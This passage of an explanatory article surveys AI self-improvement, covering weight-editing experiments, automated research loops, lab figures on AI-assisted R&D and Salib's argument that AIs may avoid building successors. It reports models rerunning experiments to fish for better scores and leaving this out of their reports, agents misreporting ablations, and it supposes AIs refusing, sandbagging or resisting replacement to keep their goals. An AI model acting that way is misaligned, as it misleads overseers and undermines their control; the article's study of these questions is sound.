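Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions under new rules. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model gave up in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The edit from session 2 raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, and the one from session 8 raised it by 6.6, to 63.8%. Each gain is very unlikely to be due to luck.

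The paper emphasizes that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated edits would appear in order of increasing accuracy one time in six by chance. The sessions are good evidence that the model can sometimes improve itself, but not that it can keep improving.

The best edit added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer that uses *linear attention*, a form of attention that needs less compute and keeps a running memory of the text. A higher bias makes this memory fade faster, which may help the model escape from a loop. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so much of the gain probably comes from finishing answers rather than from better reasoning, as with the smaller Qwen.

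Raising the token limit has a much larger effect than any of these edits. The unedited model got about 19% of the problems right with a limit of 4,096 tokens, judging from the report's figures, and 57% of similar problems with a limit of 16,384. An edit, however, adds no computation to later answers.

### Repairing deliberate damage

When a model fails to improve itself, it is hard to tell whether it edited badly or no good edit existed. To avoid this problem, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows in the output grid of layer 30 with random numbers, typically 200 times as large as that grid's normal weights. The damaged copy got every problem wrong. They then had the undamaged model try to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

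The model found that activations grew sharply from layer to layer and wrongly suspected the earliest layers. After several failed edits, it compared the largest weight with the median in each of the grids through which layers write to the residual stream. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in a grid in layer 30, and at most 162 times the median in every other grid.

The model first tried limiting the weights in layer 30 and layer 0 to five times the median, which made more answers run out of tokens. Then it set the limit at 15 times the median and applied it to layer 30 and 19 other grids, and the copy began to solve problems. The model also tried resetting some other values, but undid this when it hurt performance.

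The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of the repair separately. The change to layer 30 alone brought accuracy back to 55.0%, while the changes to the other 19 grids alone left the copy broken. The model had found the real fault, but it lost about 40% of the possible benefit by also changing healthy weights.

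The repair also helped on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. Accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the original model's accuracy. This makes sense if a single source of huge numbers was disrupting everything.

The values the model left in the eight rows are random numbers of a more normal size, unrelated to the original ones, so it did not work out what the damaged weights used to do. The network can evidently manage without those rows, since it did as well as before on a set of easy problems when the researchers replaced them with noise only 20 times the usual size. The repair required finding an outlier and shrinking it, which an engineer could have done with a short script.

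### What larger models did differently

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family. The percentages are accuracy on new problems:

| Model | Editing a copy of itself | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4B | Broke the copy, then withdrew its edits | 0% before and after |
| 9B | 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
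| 27B | 57.2% to 58.3% | 0% to 33.0% |

Most of the 2B model's code didn't run. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights, and when a test showed that this hurt performance, they guessed again. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't detect edits that broke correct answers. The 27B model based its edit on a measurement and revised its conclusion when test results contradicted it. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale improved the experiments around the edit more than the edit itself.

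They describe the ability as emerging with scale, which is a lot to conclude from four models and about one session per model for each task. The comparison in the middle column is also uneven, because the 27B model succeeded only with the shorter token limit, which left time for more tests. At the limit the smaller models had, it withdrew its edit. The repair is a fairer comparison because all four models had the same conditions.

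The 27B model had no obvious advantage in working on its own weights, since it learned about them only through programs and tests. To show that a model has privileged access to its own weights, researchers would need to find that it edits them better than another equally capable model does.

### Whether any of this is beyond people

No person could pick out the pattern in 17,253 numbers without a calculator. Goedecke calls this superhuman mental arithmetic, not superhuman research, because a person with a plotting program can see the same pattern at a glance. Astra also relied on human methods. To find the parts of a small text model that copy earlier text, it multiplied weight matrices, a technique that interpretability researchers had published and the prompt had not mentioned.

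Takehi and colleagues had trained a network to back a car up and then jump it over a strip, but it had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure. With no tools and no way to test its changes, it edited 3.5% of the weights, about 6,000 numbers, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. This result is harder to dismiss because ordinary training had produced the weights and Astra couldn't search by trial and error, so it must have understood something about how the network controlled the car. But Maier notes that this is one edit on one task, and someone would need to repeat it with other controllers to find out how far the ability extends.

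Models are already fast at some of this work. A person would almost certainly need more than four minutes to turn 20,486 weights into an exact program. But models can also be slow. In the Qwen edit, Astra spent eight hours on what a solver does in a couple of minutes.

On larger networks, Astra succeeded mostly through search guided by measurement. When it wrote its Go network without running it, the network won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. When Astra could use 50 batches of runs to test its ideas, its network won 70% to 79%. More tests didn't always help. On Qwen's instruction-following test, Astra's edit scored 49.0% with a budget of 10 batches and 39.9% with 25. Takehi and colleagues ran each budget once, so this difference may be due to chance, but Astra's success shouldn't have depended on chance if it reliably understood Qwen's weights.

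Goedecke compares editing weights to editing a compiled program's machine code. Language models can also edit machine code, but changing the source code and recompiling is usually better. Similarly, Goedecke expects AI systems to speed up AI research by improving how people train networks, not by adjusting the weights afterward.

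## AI systems doing AI research, and how much understanding that needs

An AI system can improve AI in three ways. It can edit a model's weights directly, which has achieved the least so far. It can change the code, data or method used in training and then train a new model. Or it can rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, without changing its weights. The last two require measuring whether a change helped, but not knowing what any weight means.

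### Search guided by a score

In a doctoral defense at Stanford, Yang (2026) wrote the basic loop for the first route as four lines of code. A language model reads the training code and proposes an idea. The system turns the idea into a code change, runs the changed code and records a score. It then uses all the scores so far to come up with better ideas, and none of these steps involves inspecting the weights.

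Yang tried this on two tasks. One was to fine-tune a model to solve math problems, and the other was to train a small GPT to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible.

| Task | Starting point | After the search | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the GPT | 36.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search slightly beat people on the math task, but people were more than nine times as fast on the GPT task. The human math result came from a course assignment and the GPT record from a public leaderboard, so people had probably tried much harder on the GPT task.

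One idea was to imitate how people keep intermediate results in mind while doing mathematics. The program saved expressions from earlier answers and added some of them to later prompts. This improved on the starting score by 10%, and that improvement counts whether or not the comparison with human memory is accurate.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used a similar loop on production software. Gemini models proposed changes to a program, automatic tests scored them, and the best versions went into later prompts. AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster. This shortened training time by only 1%, because the calculation took up about a twentieth of that time.

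*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applied the approach to network designs, training data and training methods. In 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 network designs, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet, a human design. The best beat it by 0.97 points, which the paper describes as nearly triple the gain from recent human work. The system also invented training methods that beat GRPO, a popular form of learning by trial and error, by up to 12.5 points on a math test.

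A search this large will find some winners by luck. If 1,350 changes had no effect and chance moved each score by a typical 0.3 points, the best would still look about one point better than the original. Researchers therefore need to retest the winners, and someone has to make sure the system doesn't repeat a test until it gets a good score.

### Models that write their own training data

A model can also produce text for further training. In 2025 researchers at MIT described *self-adapting language models*, which read a passage and write notes on it, such as facts that follow from it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its notes and tested it on questions without showing it the passage. They then trained it to write more notes like those that had led to good answers. After fine-tuning on the new notes, it answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning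 on the passages alone. But as the model learned from more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

Yang trained a model from scratch, fine-tuned it to write new documents related to existing ones, and trained a new model on both the originals and the new documents. This method achieved about 40% of the improvement that unlimited real text gave over training repeatedly on the originals. It did not need a more capable teacher. The new documents seem to help by drawing out connections between texts, such as a novel and its screenplay, that ordinary training makes little use of.

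In all these experiments, gradient descent still set the weights. The models chose what the networks would learn from, and they could do this without being able to interpret the resulting weights.

### Rewriting the software around a model

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was supposed to rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, each made up of a language model and the program that runs it. It picks an agent, has it edit its own program, and tests the new version. Versions that still work go into the archive even if they score lower than the versions they came from, because further edits to a mediocre version may produce a good one.

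On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights stayed the same, and the improvement came from changes such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts and choosing between them.

The rules for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed as well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in some later systems, agents can also rewrite the procedure that modifies them. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes two other variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

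### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give figures on how much of each company's work AI now does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports another figure that Anthropic released in September.

| Laboratory | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
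| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", September 2026 | 26% |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time per human workday, August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person intervened | Over half |

These numbers are hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Running time is also a poor measure of output, because three agents can work all day on something that turns out to be useless. Code is also the easiest part of research to hand over to AI. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people at both companies set the research priorities.

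Anthropic also tests every new model on how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model would score 60 on its own, and the strong model would score 80 if it learned from correct answers. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap, which would mean a score of 64.6. The agents closed 97%, for a score of 79.4, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to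 models of the size Anthropic sells.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises access for independent evaluators, who could check such numbers. One of them, the nonprofit METR, has already studied how much AI speeds up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusions that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

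Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a cleaner but much narrower test. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on one task, speeding up a fine-tuning program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The test doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

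### Where models fall short

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models can make a discovery without help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

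Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye excluded gains from rerunning nearly identical experiments and accounted for how much the method slowed training. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report at all. Newer models that had probably memorized the human paper still couldn't match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem.

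Epoch has also tested models on tasks its own employees do, such as planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault is especially bad for self-improvement, because a system that can't recognize better work may keep the wrong changes.

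Anthropic's 52-fold speedup and Epoch's 15% are compatible. A program's running time can be measured quickly and reliably, so a model can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that make it faster. Testing a new training method takes much longer, the scores vary by chance, and someone has to judge whether the idea is new. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents that write whole research papers, warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone.

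Yang told Der Spiegel that verification is "the real gap" on the way to self-improving systems, and that people still decide which part of the code the AI should work on. Schlak (2026) also interviewed the computer scientist Jeff Clune in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He cofounded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he has a stake in the answer.

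### The time a training run takes

Even excellent AI researchers would have to wait for training to finish. Suppose a laboratory takes 100 days to develop a model. The training run takes 80 of them and can't be shortened, and the other 20 go to writing code, planning and analysis. If AI does that other work ten times as fast, it takes 2 days, and the whole cycle takes 82. That is only about 1.2 times as fast. The general rule is

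speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/k)

where f is the share of the time that can't be shortened and k is how much faster the rest becomes. Here f is 0.8, so even if the other work took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1.25.

This limits how many cycles fit into a year, but not how much better the model gets in each one. Researchers can try ideas on small models, which train quickly, and save the long run for the best. They can also make the long run more efficient. If AI found a way to reach the same result in half the training time, the cycle would take 42 days and be about 2.4 times as fast as at the start. So METR's estimate that progress has doubled doesn't contradict the example.

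OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes other limits. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that computing power was not the bottleneck for the agents it tested. But writing a research paper usually takes much less computation than building a leading model, so this result is weak evidence about what limits the largest laboratories.

Weight editing could remove the wait for the 80-day training run. If a system could find and test an equally useful edit in 3 days, the whole cycle would take 5 days and be 20 times as fast. Nothing close to this has happened. The edits that helped language models mostly stopped them from repeating themselves, whereas a full training run puts information from trillions of tokens into the weights. To write this information in directly, a system would need to know where it should go and what else each change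 would affect. That would require either a much better understanding of weights than anyone has shown or a way to search for edits that takes little compute.

### AI agents that study networks

If AI can automate other research, it might also automate the work of explaining networks. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI gave GPT-4 pieces of text marked with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the actual activations, and most scored poorly.

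Goodfire's agents did much better in November 2026, partly because they could run experiments on a neuron instead of only looking at examples. Agents have been less reliable at explaining behavior. For example, the agent that looked for Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden motive usually failed to find it.

A wrong report can be hard to notice. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, presents a system that checks whether interpretability studies by AI agents followed their plans, whether the experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether the findings extend to new cases. One problem was that agents reported switching off parts of a network when their code showed they hadn't. The talk argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless some of the checking is automatic too, but that nobody yet has good tools for checking the agents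 that do it.

One person can't read the code behind a million studies. At one minute per neuron, checking descriptions of the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would take about three years without a break. Checking 400 chosen at random would take less than seven hours and show the share of wrong descriptions to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to compare two agents, but it wouldn't find the few wrong descriptions that hide something dangerous.

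*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI is likely to make useful progress on interpretability, as long as programs can verify the results automatically. Simple versions of automated research may therefore work only for safety problems with a precisely specified goal. Predicting a neuron's activation is such a problem, but it is much harder to specify what counts as finding everything important about a model.

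*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps the person who uses it. For example, if a model makes a prediction about a patient, a good explanation should help the doctor notice when the prediction is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving doctors a mix of correct and incorrect predictions and seeing whether the explanations help them tell the two apart. An explanation would fail this test if it only made doctors more confident.

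### Whether an AI has reason to hold back

Search can improve whatever someone can measure, but a new model's goals are hard to measure. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this gives a capable AI a reason not to build a better one. People worry about highly capable AI because it might have goals that conflict with theirs and the ability to get its way. An AI considering building a more capable successor faces the same danger. Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" as metaphors, and the argument requires only that the system act as if it had goals.

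An AI could give its successor the same *objective function*, the formula that scored it during training. The successor may still not learn the same goals, because systems often learn goals that differ from the formula. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, which required keys. When they later made more keys available than it could use, it collected all of them before opening the last chest.

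Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same formula, but the successor discovers that molds are faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. To pass on its real goals, the first AI would have to find them among billions of weights, which is the same interpretability problem that people have.

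To Salib, recognizing the danger seems easier than doing advanced AI research, which seems easier than making sure that a successor has the right goals. If the abilities arrive in that order, an AI will see the risk before it can improve itself, and will hold back until it can control the result. Salib also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

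At present, people mostly decide when to train a new model, so a reluctant AI would have to refuse to help, persuade them not to, or do bad work on purpose. The faster progress that METR reports therefore doesn't refute Salib's argument, but does show that it offers little protection while companies are pushing ahead.

An AI could also choose improvements that carry less risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at programming without any change to its weights. An AI could also test changes on temporary copies and delete them afterward. But if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, even an exact copy is a competitor. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively safe improvement, but says that building it would take many visible steps and that running much faster might change what a system values.

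The choice also depends on what would happen if the AI waited. If it expects its makers to replace it with a model that has different goals, it may prefer to take a chance on a successor it has helped to shape. Some AIs may not care whether their goals survive, so they would have no reason to wait. Even if Salib's argument holds for most AIs, self-improvement could still happen, because it would take only one exception.

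Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that people may not like what an AI considers an improvement. Even if Salib is right, an AI that learned to find its goals in its weights and pass them on would no longer have a reason to hold back from improving itself, whether or not those goals were good for people.
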